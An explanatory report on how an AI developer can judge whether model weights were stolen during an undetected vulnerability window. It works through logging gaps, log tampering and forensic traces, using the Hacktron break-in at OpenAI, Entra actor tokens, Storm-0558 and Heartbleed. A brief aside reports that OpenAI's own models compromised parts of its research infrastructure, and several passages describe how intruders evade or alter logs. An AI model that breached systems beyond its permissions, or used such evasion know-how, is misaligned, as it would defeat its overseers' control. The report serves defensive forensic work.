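# Assessing whether model weights were stolen during an undetected vulnerability window

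## The question, and why stolen weights are hard to notice

Model weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training is the long process of adjusting them until the model does its work well, and most of what a developer pays for in training ends up in the weights. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's permission, and the developer can't enforce its usage rules, monitor that use or stop it by banning accounts. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that researchers have worried for years that foreign adversaries or criminals could steal the weights of models that companies never release.

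Sometimes a company that holds model weights discovers a serious flaw in its systems that has been open for weeks or years. It must then judge whether anyone used the flaw to copy the weights. The logs it needs (records of logins, file reads and network connections) often have gaps or no longer exist. That judgment affects whom the company has to notify, how it guards its next model, and whether it should plan for someone else running the current one.

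### About a terabyte, in many places

Model weights are large files, but small by data-centre standards. A model with 1 trillion parameters takes up about 1 terabyte if each parameter is stored in 8 bits (1 byte), or 2 terabytes at 16 bits. A portable drive can hold either version.

Developers seldom keep only one copy of a model's weights. The cluster of machines that trains the model saves them at intervals, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. Inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests, load the weights into memory, and a popular model runs on many of them. Backups add more copies. If the developer rents computing power from a cloud company, or sells the model through one, there are also copies on hardware that the developer does not operate. Each of these places has its own administrators, software and access rights, and so its own possible flaws. Programs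 also read the weights constantly in normal operation. For example, a server reads the whole model again when it restarts, and a thief's read can look much the same.

Stolen weights are hard to notice because the thief takes a copy, while the original stays in place and keeps serving customers. Many other digital crimes are discovered through their consequences. For example, cardholders dispute charges on stolen cards, and a ransomware gang has to contact its victim to get paid. Someone who runs stolen weights on private machines for their own purposes may never do anything the owner would notice.

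The owner also cannot revoke the stolen copy. When a password leaks, the company can change it, and the old one stops working because it was only useful on a system the company controls. Stolen weights can run without the owner's systems, so the copy will still work after the owner fixes the flaw, protects the remaining copies, and releases a better model.

### The vulnerability window

A vulnerability window is the time from when a flaw first became usable by an attacker until someone closed it. Five events mark the history of such a flaw:

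```
introduced ---- reachable ---- found ---- closed ---- investigation begun
                |<--- vulnerability window --->|
```

A programmer introduces a flaw by writing faulty code, or an administrator by setting a permission too broadly. The flaw may do no harm for a long time. The window opens only when an outsider can reach it, for instance because the operator has installed the faulty program on a server that faces the internet. "Found" here means found by someone who will get the flaw fixed. An attacker may have found it long before, in which case it was a zero-day, a flaw unknown to those able to fix it. The date of that earlier discovery is usually the only one missing. The company can start investigating whether anyone used the flaw before closing it, but under pressure it will tend to repair first and investigate later. By then its systems may have deleted the logs from the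 early part of the window.

### Four claims and three findings

Public discussion of a flaw tends to run together four claims that need separate evidence:

1. Existence: the flaw was there and open to attack.
2. Exploitation: somebody used it.
3. Access: an intruder who used it could get from there to the weights.
4. Exfiltration: the weights left the owner's control without permission.

Theft through a particular flaw requires existence, access, exploitation and exfiltration, and none of these follows from the one before. Engineers can establish that the flaw existed by reading code and settings. They can also study access without knowing whether an intruder ever came, by tracing which accounts and machines could read the weights and whether the flaw provided a path to them. They have to check the permissions as they stood during the window, which may differ from today's. Exploitation and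 exfiltration are past actions by a person or program, so establishing them requires traces of those actions.

Each claim depends on the one before it, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, there is a 20 percent chance that somebody exploited a flaw, a 25 percent chance that such an intruder could reach the weights, and a 40 percent chance that an intruder who could reach them copied them. The chance of theft through this flaw is then 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.40, or 2 percent. If the company can rule out any access to the weights, that chance is zero, even if someone exploited the flaw.

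An investigation can find evidence of theft, evidence against theft, or no evidence either way. Evidence of theft is traces that a theft would leave and innocent activity would be unlikely to leave. Investigators have evidence against theft if they searched where a theft would have left traces, had records good enough to show them, and found none. They have no evidence either way if the records are missing, too coarse, or cover only the last part of the window. A company can truthfully say "We have no evidence that the weights were stolen" in either of the last two cases, so the statement is nearly useless to readers who do not know what the company was able to check.

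What separates the two is the detection probability, the chance that an investigation would have found traces if exploitation had occurred. Take 1,000 companies with the same kind of flaw and suppose that intruders exploited it at 100 of them. If investigations catch 90 percent of real cases and raise no false alarms, they find 90 and miss 10. The other 910 companies hear that their investigators found nothing, and 10 of those 910, about 1 percent, had an intruder all the same. Now let the investigations catch only 10 percent. They miss 90 cases, 990 companies get the reassuring message, and about 9 percent of these had an intruder. The starting estimate was 10 percent, so the weak investigation has taught them almost nothing. (An intruder who never used the flaw cannot have stolen weights through it, so evidence against exploitation counts against theft as well.)

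### The Hacktron case

In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron broke into OpenAI's systems in order to report what they found. Their account, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), in *Hacking OpenAI*, carries the online handles of Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini. (The break-in is unrelated to the incident of the same month in which, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI's own models compromised parts of its research infrastructure.)

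The researchers began with OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on another company's software, Discourse. Discourse relied on an image-processing library with a known kind of flaw, and early on 25 July the researchers used it to take control of the forum. They then used a second weakness, in the system that lets people sign in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts, to take over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. One employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's internal code repository. The researchers used that connection to open a harmless pull request (a proposed code change) as proof of access. They stopped all testing at about 15:30 UTC. OpenAI confirmed at 22:49 that it had fixed its side, by Hacktron's count roughly 14 hours after the first report.

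We know that the flaws existed and were exploited because the people who exploited them published the fact. It is harder to judge what they could have accessed. The team got into the forum and employees' accounts, and gained the ability to propose changes to internal code. Pedhapati told CBS News that the team could also have read users' conversations with ChatGPT, and the researchers said they could have reached email and Slack where users had connected them. No one has reported access to the weights. A code repository normally holds programs, not terabyte-sized model files, but a reader can also learn a good deal from internal code about where such files are and which systems handle them. It is therefore unknown how much further the team would have had to go to reach the weights. The researchers did not try to find out, because they chose a form of proof that would keep them from learning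 anything sensitive.

Dünya's *Üç araştırmacı Claude ile OpenAI’nin sistemine girdi*, a Turkish newspaper report, states that nothing indicates OpenAI's weights were stolen, and that the Hacktron team says it downloaded no source code. This is reasonable evidence about Hacktron's own access, though it rests largely on the team's word. It doesn't show whether anyone else had got in the same way earlier.

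To judge that, one would want the dates of the window, and only the later ones are known.

| Event | Forum flaw | Sign-on weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | Before a 2025 change to the library's code | Unknown |
| Reachable at OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown |
| Found by Hacktron | 23–24 July 2026 | By 25 July 2026 |
| Closed | Fix ready 27 July 2026 | 25 July 2026 |
| Investigation of earlier use | None announced, as far as is known | None announced, as far as is known |

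According to rootxharsh and colleagues, the library's developers had changed the faulty code the year before but had not documented the change as a security fix, and the packaged version the forum depended on never received it. Trent (2026), in the critical commentary *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, says the repair went unflagged for a year. During that time, anyone who read the library's public change history closely could have recognised the flaw. There is not even a rough figure for the sign-on weakness. The Hacker News, a security news site, noted on 19 September that OpenAI had not publicly described it.

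An intruder could get from the forum to the employees' accounts only while both flaws were open. That window opened on the later of the two unknown starting dates and closed on 25 July, when OpenAI repaired the sign-on system, two days before Discourse had its own fix ready. But the forum may not have been the only way in. Trent points out that the escalation came from OpenAI's sign-on system, not Discourse, so an intruder who controlled any other service on the same sign-on path would have had the same result. If that is right, an investigation confined to the forum would be too narrow, and the relevant window is the whole time the sign-on weakness existed.

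When a flaw becomes "usable by an attacker" also depends on the attacker. The researchers first tried Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and could not get a dependable attack out of it. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5, which produced a working one within about three hours, according to CNA's *Researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI's internal systems*. Pedhapati told CBS News that without such help the whole job would have taken him two to three months. For a small team in a hurry, the flaw therefore became usable in practice on about 24 July. A state intelligence service with specialists and months to spare could have used it well before that. Since such a service might want the weights, an investigator should start the window when the most capable plausible attacker could have used the flaw. In this case, that moves the start back by an unknown amount, possibly a year or more.

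OpenAI may not have noticed an earlier intruder. Hacktron attacked the same image library at a number of companies, sending thousands of images and repeatedly crashing the programs that processed them. TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours* reports that the researchers knew of only one company, Shopify, that detected any of this. Others may have noticed and kept quiet, so the true detection rate could be higher than the researchers could tell. Still, the absence of an alarm at any of these companies is weak evidence that nobody had broken in.

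OpenAI's public response concerned the repair. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CNA that the company had narrowed the permissions of the forum's sign-in tokens, the digital passes issued after a login, and had revoked the affected tokens and sessions. Revoking access is the proper remedy for stolen logins, but there is no equivalent for stolen weights. The statement, as quoted by CNA and CBS News, does not address whether anyone used the flaws before Hacktron did. OpenAI may have searched its logs and answered that question to its own satisfaction, but outsiders have no evidence either way.

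OpenAI had been more specific in May 2026, after malicious code from a compromised software package reached two employees' devices. The Hacker News reported at the time that the company acknowledged unauthorised access to a limited set of internal code repositories. OpenAI said a small amount of credential material had been transferred out of them, and that no other information or code was affected. A reader can distinguish what the intruders accessed from what they took, and can ask how the company knows.

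## What logs record and how they fail

When a company can tell what an intruder took and what they left alone, it usually knows from logs. Each kind of log covers only part of what people and programs do. No single log would cover all four steps of a theft in which somebody signs in with a stolen employee account, gives that account permission to open the storage area with the weights, reads a 1-terabyte model and sends it to a machine outside the company.

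### Six kinds of log

| Kind of log | What it records | What copying a weight file would leave there | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and login | Who signed in, when, from where and by what method | A sign-in by an account that can read the weights, perhaps from an odd address | Everything the account did afterwards |
| Cloud control actions | Changes to accounts, permissions, machines and storage | A new permission, a new machine, or a copy of a whole disk | Plain reads by an account that already had permission |
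| Reads of stored files | Which account read which file, and when | A read of each weight file | Where the data went next |
| Network flows | Addresses, times and amounts of data | A large transfer to an unfamiliar address | Which file the data came from |
| Host activity | Programs and commands that ran on one machine | An unusual program opening the weight files | Machines that have no monitoring software |
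| Application | Requests to one program, and its errors | Traces of the break-in, such as strange requests or crashes | What the intruder did after moving on |

The file-read log is the closest thing to a direct record of copying. Developers usually split a large model into many files, so a full copy would appear as a long run of reads by one account. Investigators also need the login logs to find out who was behind the account, the control logs to find out how it got permission, and the network logs to find out whether the data then left the company. They match entries across these logs by account, address and time, which works only if the machines' clocks agree.

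Vought (2026), in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, orders US federal agencies to keep logs that investigators can use to answer much the same questions. The logs must show who performed an operation, which network addresses were involved, which items someone accessed, who gained new privileges, and how much data of what type an incident affected. Vought directs the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and his memo binds only federal agencies. But official advice on logging is scarce, and Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector* treats the memo as a benchmark for private companies too.

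### Events that no log recorded

Cloud providers distinguish control actions, such as creating a machine, from reading and writing data. They normally log control actions by default. Reads are far more numerous, and every stored entry costs money, so the three largest providers have left most read logging for the customer to switch on. As of 2025, Amazon's CloudTrail service did not record reads of individual files in S3 storage unless the customer enabled what Amazon calls data events. Google's Data Access logs were off by default for its storage service. Microsoft's Azure did not keep a record of reads from a storage account until the customer created a diagnostic setting. Defaults and customer settings change, and read logging turned on after a flaw is discovered does not cover earlier reads, so investigators need to establish what was being logged during the window.

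Even careful organisations have equipment that their logs don't cover. Vought's memo rates agencies' logging from level 0 to level 4. To reach level 4, an agency must have at least 95 percent of its equipment and software in a central inventory, and usable logs for at least 95 percent of that inventory. An agency could meet both requirements with almost a tenth of its equipment and software unlogged.

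Sometimes the customer has no setting to turn on. In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Entra ID, the service through which Microsoft's business customers manage accounts and sign-ins. Each customer has its own separate area there, called a tenant. Mollema (2025), in *One Token to rule them all*, explains that he could have acted as any user in almost any tenant in the world, including its most powerful administrators. (He had no access to Microsoft's separate national clouds and could not test those.)

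The attack combined two weaknesses. Microsoft's own services used undocumented "actor tokens", which let one service act on behalf of a user when it contacted another service. An old interface for reading and changing Entra data accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from. A token from Mollema's test tenant therefore worked in other people's tenants.

Log entries were missing at every stage. Entra wrote none when it issued an actor token. The holder could then produce passes for individual users without contacting Entra again, so that step left no entry either. The old interface didn't log reads, so an intruder could have read a victim's user details, security policies and some disk-recovery keys without leaving a record in the victim's logs.

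Entra did usually write an audit entry when someone changed an account or a permission, but the entry would appear to come from a real administrator. Mollema noticed that these entries combined the administrator's username with the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange. He and two colleagues developed a search for that combination, which excludes a few legitimate operations that also produce it.

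If a company stored its weights in Azure, an intruder posing as a top administrator could have studied the company's accounts without leaving a log entry. To reach the weights, the intruder would still have had to obtain rights over the storage itself, and by Mollema's account, that change should have been logged. A company that had kept its audit entries for the whole window could look for it.

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft released a fix worldwide three days later. On 4 September it listed the flaw as CVE-2025-55241 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. According to Mollema, Microsoft found no abuse in its internal telemetry, the monitoring data it collects on its own systems. This is somewhat reassuring, but he doesn't say when the window opened or how far back the telemetry reached, and customers have no read logs to check the finding against. SecurityWeek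 quotes Microsoft's notice that customers need take no action to resolve the vulnerability. That was true of the repair, but customers worried about earlier use still needed to run a search like Mollema's before the old log entries expired.

### The signing key that Storm-0558 stole

In 2023 Microsoft had to investigate the theft of a signing key, which, like model weights, a thief can use after merely copying it. Microsoft's systems use this cryptographic secret to certify that a login token is genuine. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and that several investigators link to the Chinese government, used the key to forge tokens. With these it read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts, including the mailboxes of the US Commerce Secretary. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review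 Board, a panel that the US government set up to examine major incidents.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and had meant to retire it in March 2021. A separate flaw made tokens signed with it also work for business mailboxes. Microsoft established all this within about two weeks of the first report, but could not determine how the group had got the key. Its staff drew up 46 hypotheses, including an insider who took the key while it was being created and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. Teams were assigned to investigate them and were still working nine months later. The board found that Microsoft did not have the logs or other forensic data to determine how or when the theft happened.

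In September 2023 Microsoft published what it called the most probable route by which Storm-0558 had stolen the key. A signing system had crashed in April 2021 and produced a dump, a file containing a copy of the program's memory. Microsoft wrote that the dump had included the key by mistake and had then been moved to a less protected network. Storm-0558 had taken over an engineer's account in 2021, and that account had access to the file's location. Microsoft admitted that it had no logs of the exfiltration. Soon after publication it realised that it had not found any dump containing the key, but it did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

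The crash-dump story described how the intruder could have obtained the key, and Microsoft presented it as what had probably happened. A company that finds a plausible path to its model weights can make the same mistake. It can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that no theft happened because the path seems unlikely.

Microsoft knows that someone stole the key only because the thief used it on Microsoft's own services. Once Microsoft revoked the key, any further attempt to sign with it had to be malicious, and engineers could search for those attempts. If a thief ran stolen weights on their own machines, the owner of the weights would have no similar records to search.

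### Records that expired

Most operators delete log entries after a fixed retention period, since storage is expensive and old entries are rarely needed. This can make it hard to tell when even a known intrusion began, as in the Storm-0558 case. Microsoft dates the first access to mailboxes to 15 May 2023, 32 days before the State Department reported the problem. The board heard that the group may have started earlier, because Microsoft's date rested on a standard log retention of 30 days. When the earliest trace of an intrusion is close to the oldest surviving log entry, the intrusion may have begun before the surviving records do. Microsoft's date does have some support, because the company found that the first malicious access came only days after the group had set up servers for the operation.

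Dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and detection, suggests how long logs need to be kept. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), by Google's incident-response business Mandiant, draws on the company's 2025 investigations. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage cases it was 122 days. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that intruders install on network equipment to keep their access, averaged 393 days. For each of these dwell times and several retention periods, the table gives the number of days at the start of the intrusion that would already be missing from the logs on the day of detection.

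| Retention period | All cases (median 14 days) | Espionage (median 122 days) | BRICKSTORM (average 393 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0 | 92 | 363 |
| 90 days | 0 | 32 | 303 |
| 6 months | 0 | 0 | about 210 |
| 12 months | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| 18 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days, so if an intrusion goes undetected for longer, the logs from when the intruder got in are gone. Jurgen Kutscher, who heads Mandiant's consulting business, writes in *M-Trends 2026* that organisations then cannot see the entry point or the full extent of the intrusion, and advises keeping logs well beyond 90 days (Kutscher, 2026).

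The 14-day median dwell time is a poor guide to weight theft. It includes many intrusions by criminals who announce themselves, as attackers did in 44 percent of Mandiant's ransomware cases. A thief who wants to run a model in private has no reason to announce the theft, so the espionage figure is probably closer. Even that figure is likely too low, because it leaves out intrusions that nobody ever detects.

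An investigation into a vulnerability window may need old logs, possibly from a year or more back in the Hacktron case. Entries keep expiring until someone orders the deletion to stop. When Google found a flaw in its social network Google+, its logs covered only two weeks.

The US government tried to require longer log retention and then retreated. After the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders reached federal agencies through a software supplier, several agencies lacked the logs they needed to investigate, according to Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize 'insight' from cyber data logging* (2026). In response, OMB's 2021 memo *M-21-31* set a baseline of 12 months in active storage and 18 months in cheaper "cold" storage for priority logs. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that 20 of 23 agencies missed the August 2023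 deadline for the memo's third maturity level, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026).

Vought rescinded M-21-31 on 22 May 2026, arguing that keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use had proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Agencies must now keep logs immediately searchable for at least six months and retrievable with some preparation for at least one year. His argument has merit. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend federal networks, notes in its August 2026 guide to the new rule that retention is of little use if analysts cannot search the right data in time. Still, a log kept for only the one-year minimum would miss the first four weeks of an average BRICKSTORM intrusion.

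The argument from cost is also weaker for model weights than for a whole agency, because a record of who read a few storage areas is small compared with everything else a large organisation logs. The Cyber Safety Review Board asked cloud companies to log all access to signing keys, and to keep those logs while a key is in use and for at least two years afterwards, with ten years or more for some valuable kinds of log. A developer could adopt the same rule for each model, though it might count the years from when the model stops being valuable to a thief, which can be after it goes out of service.

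### Records that the intruder altered

An intruder with enough control over a machine can delete its logs, stop it from writing new ones, or change individual entries. Mandiant reports, without naming a victim, that sophisticated intruders clear system logs and disguise changes to files, which can make it nearly impossible to reconstruct when they stole data. The most successful alterations are hard to document because they leave the log looking normal.

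The usual protection is to send every entry to a separate store as soon as the machine writes it. An intruder on the machine can then suppress or falsify later entries, but cannot reach the ones already sent. Mandiant recommends this, together with an alarm that goes off when a machine unexpectedly stops sending entries. Vought's memo adds regular hashing at its third maturity level. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and investigators can recompute it later to check whether the file has changed. This reveals changes made after the hashing, but not entries that were false when they arrived.

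The central store then has to be protected from tampering. If the same administrators control the store and the machines that hold the weights, an intruder with a single stolen account may be able to alter both. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) reports that CISA wants operators to treat logging equipment as critical to security, since an intruder who takes it over can corrupt the evidence. For the most important records, CISA's guide provides for immutable storage, in which nobody can change an entry once it is written.

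### Thefts that looked like legitimate use

Even a complete and accurate log may not show whether weights were stolen. In the Storm-0558 intrusions, the mail system accepted the group's forged tokens as those of real users, and the group sometimes connected from servers near its targets, so its activity looked much like ordinary mail traffic.

The State Department detected the intrusion with a custom rule nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". Its analysts had spent years working out which programs normally open mailboxes, and the rule raised an alert when any other program opened one. The analysts investigated the alerts of June 2023 even though the activity could have been normal and earlier alerts from the same rule had been false alarms. The group had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

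The rule depended on a log called MailItemsAccessed, which Microsoft then supplied only to customers with a premium licence. Few if any of the other victims had one. The Commerce Department first heard from Microsoft that the group had taken its data on 21 June, and learned from later logs that the access had begun on 6 June. It could not check the earlier period itself because Microsoft had not collected MailItemsAccessed for customers without the licence. The board also heard that few organisations analysed this very large log in detail, so a customer with the licence could still have missed the intrusion.

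Weights are in some ways easier to monitor than mailboxes, which thousands of people open from many places. Only a few programs need to read a complete model: inference servers when they start, training and testing jobs, and backups. A read by any other account should stand out. If the intruder controls one of the expected programs, investigators can compare its reads with other records. Suppose a server restarted 40 times in a month but read the whole model 41 times. Investigators would need to explain the extra read, which may turn out to be a failed restart. If the intruder instead copied weights already loaded on the server, there would be no extra read, and investigators would have to rely on host and network logs.

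### Logs lost by accident

On 2 September 2024, at about 23:00 UTC, some of Microsoft's monitoring agents, the programs that upload log data from its cloud services, began to malfunction. Engineers had released a fix for one bug in the log collection service, and the fix triggered another bug in the agents, according to the company's preliminary review, quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*. According to Mitiga's *How missing logs impact cloud security*, Microsoft noticed the problem on 5 September and had a temporary workaround by 19 September, but logs for some services remained incomplete until 3 October. The customer notice that Business Insider quoted in the first report of the problem gave only the period up to 19 September.

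The failure affected several products that customers would use to investigate a suspected break-in. Cybersecurity Dive lists Entra, Defender for Cloud, Purview and Sentinel, which companies use to collect and search their security logs. SC Media's *Microsoft customer security logs misplaced due to vulnerability* adds Azure Monitor and Azure Virtual Desktop, among others. Microsoft said the failure was unrelated to a security compromise, and a company vice president told Cybersecurity Dive that Microsoft had informed all affected customers. Business Insider found no evidence of attacks resulting from the incident, though the missing log entries are one place such evidence would have appeared.

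Customers had little chance of noticing the failure because their services kept running and the affected logs, having lost only some of their entries, were not empty. An investigator who later searched September's records could easily have thought they were complete. A company can guard against this by counting entries per hour and looking for unexplained drops, or by having each system write a test entry at fixed intervals, so that a missing one reveals a gap. Zorz notes that CISA's guide includes checking whether an operator would notice that its logging had degraded.

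### A test for a silent log

When a search of a log turns up nothing, the investigator should put three questions to it:

1. Would it have recorded this act, in a form that an analyst could tell from normal use?
2. Does it cover the whole vulnerability window, without gaps?
3. Could the intruder have changed it?

The absence of any sign of theft in the log is evidence against theft only if the answers to the first two questions are yes and the answer to the third is no. How much it lowers the probability of theft is a separate calculation.

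The best way to find out whether a theft would have left a log entry is by trial. In 2023 CISA could not forge a token as Storm-0558 had done, because it did not have the stolen key. It instead imitated how the group took mail from the accounts, and concluded that the group could not have avoided leaving entries in MailItemsAccessed. A later examination of the group's tools confirmed that the imitation was accurate. An AI company can run a similar test by copying a weight file through the path that the flaw opened and then looking for the entry. It has to use the logging settings that applied during the window. It should also check that the entry has enough detail, since CISA warns that logs can arrive late, carry unreliable times or hold only summaries. For example, an hourly total of data read from storage might not reveal one copy of a model among the reads from dozens of restarts.

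Answering the second question requires a starting date, which is often unknown. A log that goes back six months can still provide evidence about those six months, but not about the time before. To answer the third question, investigators need to know whether the rights an intruder would have gained from the flaw, or others the intruder could then easily have obtained, included the power to change or delete the log, even if there are no signs of tampering.

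The answers depend on how the weights were taken as well as on the log. Suppose a flaw was open from March to September and gave an intruder control of some inference servers. The company had logged every read of its weight files since January, in a store that the servers could add to but not alter. This log would have shown the intruder using a different account to read the weights, so the absence of any such read is good evidence that it didn't happen. For a copy made on one of the servers from weights already in memory, the log still passes the second and third questions, but it fails the first because no file read would have taken place. The absence of a logged read is therefore not evidence against that kind of theft.

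## Traces outside the logs: disks, memory and stored network traffic

An intruder who copies weights from an inference server's memory leaves no entry in the file-read log, but still has to run a program on the server and send the data somewhere. Investigators can search the server's disk and memory for that program or its remains. If the company records its network traffic, they can also search the recordings for the intruder's messages. But few companies deliberately keep such traces, and normal operation soon destroys many of them.

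### What investigators examine

| Trace | What it can prove | How soon it decays | What deleting a cloud machine destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk image (a full copy of a disk) | A program, or a packed copy of the weights, was on the machine | Deleted files last minutes to months | Usually everything |
| Memory capture | What was running, and which connections were open, at that moment | At the next restart | Everything |
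| Accounts and programs left behind | Someone got in, and sometimes when | When someone removes them | The programs, but not accounts in a central login system |
| Comparison with known good software | Someone changed a file | When an update replaces the file | Everything |
| Use of a credential that only an intruder would use | Someone stole the credential | When the record of the use expires | Little |
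| Stored network traffic | What passed between two machines, as far as encryption allows | Days to months | Nothing, if a separate machine made the recording |

Deleting a file usually removes only its entry in the disk's index, and the contents stay until the system writes over them. That can take months on a disk that is rarely written to, but many solid-state drives clear the space themselves, sometimes within minutes. If an intruder packed the weights into an archive to send them out, investigators may find the archive, or at least its name and size in the disk's records. That would be strong evidence that somebody prepared to take the weights, but it would not show that they succeeded.

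A memory capture can reveal malicious programs that were never written to disk and keys that the intruder was using. It helps most when the intruder is still on the machine. If the intruder left months ago and the machine has restarted since, the capture is useless for this purpose.

Intruders who want to return often leave a way back in, such as an extra administrator account or a web shell, a small program on a web server that carries out an outsider's commands. These can survive for years. They are good proof of exploitation, since only a security tester has an honest reason to install one. Old backups can help to date them. For example, a web shell that appears in the 1 June backup but not the 1 May backup was probably installed in May. But an intruder may need only one visit to copy a model, so the absence of a web shell is only weak evidence against theft.

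Investigators can find altered programs by comparing the hash of each installed file with the hash of the publisher's original. This method misses files that an intruder changed and later restored.

An attempt to use a stolen credential can reveal a break-in long after it happened. Some companies plant decoys, such as a password in a configuration file that opens nothing and that no employee or program uses. Anyone who tries it has seen the file or got the password from someone who has. The company must plant the decoy before the break-in, but it keeps working after the company has fixed the flaw and scrapped the machine. A real credential can serve the same purpose once its owner has revoked it, as with Microsoft's stolen signing key. If nobody tries the decoy, that proves little, because an intruder may have missed it or had no use for it.

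Cloud computing makes much of this harder, because operators delete servers when demand falls and often replace all of them to release new software. If a flaw was open for 26 weeks on servers that the operator replaced every week, the disks and memory that remain on the day of discovery cover at most the last week. However, replacing a server also removes any programs the intruder left on it. An intruder who wanted lasting access would therefore have needed accounts or credentials kept somewhere else, and investigators can start by looking for those.

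### Heartbleed: searching old traffic for a flaw that no server logged

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, software that many websites use to encrypt connections. OpenSSL's developers released the faulty version on 14 March 2012 and the fix on 7 April 2014, so the vulnerability window lasted 754 days. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) estimates that 24 to 55 percent of the encrypted sites among the world's million most popular were vulnerable at first.

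Computers that share an encrypted connection can send each other short "heartbeat" messages to check that the other end is still there. The receiver sends back the same text. Each message states its own length, and the faulty OpenSSL did not check that figure. If the stated length was greater than the true one, the server made up the difference with whatever came next in its memory, up to about 64 kilobytes at a time. This could include passwords or the server's private encryption key. (A thief would have needed some 15 million replies to collect a terabyte, with no control over which piece of memory came back. A flaw of this kind threatens model weights mainly through the passwords and keys it exposes.)

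Tomaschik (2014), in *heartbleed OpenSSL bug CVE-2014-0160*, explained on a security mailing list that OpenSSL answered these messages itself and never passed them to the web server program. The program therefore had nothing to log. Stevens (2014), in *Heartbleed*, attacked his own test server and, as he expected, found no entry in its logs. In a statement quoted in Threatpost's *Difficulty of Detecting OpenSSL Heartbleed Attacks Adds to Problem*, Mozilla said that it had no evidence of a compromise, but also that the attack "leaves no evidence by design" and that it did not know whether anyone had used it.

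The attack left a trace in the network traffic. Encryption hid the contents of a heartbeat message but not its type or size, so a recording would show a reply larger than its request. According to The New York Times' *Study Finds No Evidence of Heartbleed Attacks Before the Bug Was Exposed* (2014), researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory began searching their recordings within days of the disclosure. The paper by Durumeric and colleagues gives fuller results, from four networks with complete recordings of at least part of the window.

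| Network | Internet addresses | Recordings from the vulnerability window |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | About 137,000 | 14–31 March 2012; February–March 2013; 23 January–7 April 2014 |
| National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center | About 65,500 | February–7 April 2014 |
| International Computer Science Institute | 512 | 1–7 April 2014 |
| Honeypot (a server set up to attract attackers) in Amazon's cloud | Not given | November 2013–7 April 2014 |

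The researchers found no attempt to use the flaw in any of these recordings up to the day of disclosure. They had good reason to trust the detector, because it found many attempts afterwards, the first of them 21 and a half hours after the disclosure. By the end of April it had found 5,948 attempts at the three networks they checked for this period, about two-thirds of them from two public services that let people test websites for the flaw. The detector could also identify successful attacks, and it found 103 attempts that drew an oversized reply from real servers.

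The coverage was much less complete. The Berkeley laboratory's recordings include about 152 of the 754 days, with two gaps of roughly ten months each. If somebody had scanned the whole internet on one random day in the window, there would have been about a 20 percent chance that the laboratory was recording that day. Counting the honeypot raises that to at most 31 percent. The laboratory also blocks scanners aggressively, and Durumeric and colleagues think this probably cut off most of the scanners that came after the disclosure before they found a server to attack. If the laboratory also did this before the disclosure, it may have blocked a scanner before the scanner sent the one message that the detector could recognise.

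Durumeric and colleagues claim only strong evidence that nobody who knew of the flaw scanned widely for vulnerable servers during the recorded periods. An attacker who picked a few servers on other networks would not appear in the recordings. That possibility mattered in April 2014 because Bloomberg News had reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the US National Security Agency had known of the flaw and used it for two years. The agency and the White House denied it. In a statement reproduced by Lawfare, the government added that if any federal agency had found the flaw, it would have told OpenSSL's developers. The Berkeley search could not settle this dispute, since an intelligence agency with particular targets would have had little reason to scan a physics laboratory.

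After the Heartbleed flaw was disclosed, website owners had to decide what to do without knowing whether anyone had stolen their keys. When the internet company CloudFlare challenged outsiders to steal the key from a test server, two succeeded within 11 hours, The New York Times reported. Of the popular sites that were still vulnerable two days after the disclosure, 73 percent repaired the flaw within a month, but only about 10 percent replaced their certificates, the files used to verify a site's key. Of those that did, 14 percent kept the same key, which made the replacement pointless. Durumeric and colleagues found that owners had replaced certificates faster after an earlier flaw in the Debian operating system, which had certainly compromised the keys. They suspect that many owners did not replace certificates after Heartbleed because they knew only that theft was possible.

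### Two sightings from before the disclosure

Soon after the Heartbleed disclosure, two people said they had found earlier attacks in their records, according to Ars Technica's *Heartbleed vulnerability may have been exploited months before patch*.

Ales Teska runs TeskaLabs, a software company whose SeaCat server had logged failed connections since late March 2014. He could produce the same log message with a Heartbleed attack script, but this test didn't rule out other causes. Errata Security's *No, we weren't scanning for hearbleed* (2014) pointed out that masscan, a harmless program for surveying the internet, causes the same error by breaking off connections halfway. One of the addresses in Teska's log belonged to Errata Security. In an update to TeskaLabs' *SeaCat and OpenSSL Heartbleed Bug* (2014), Teska withdrew his conclusion and wrote that he had no hard data either way.

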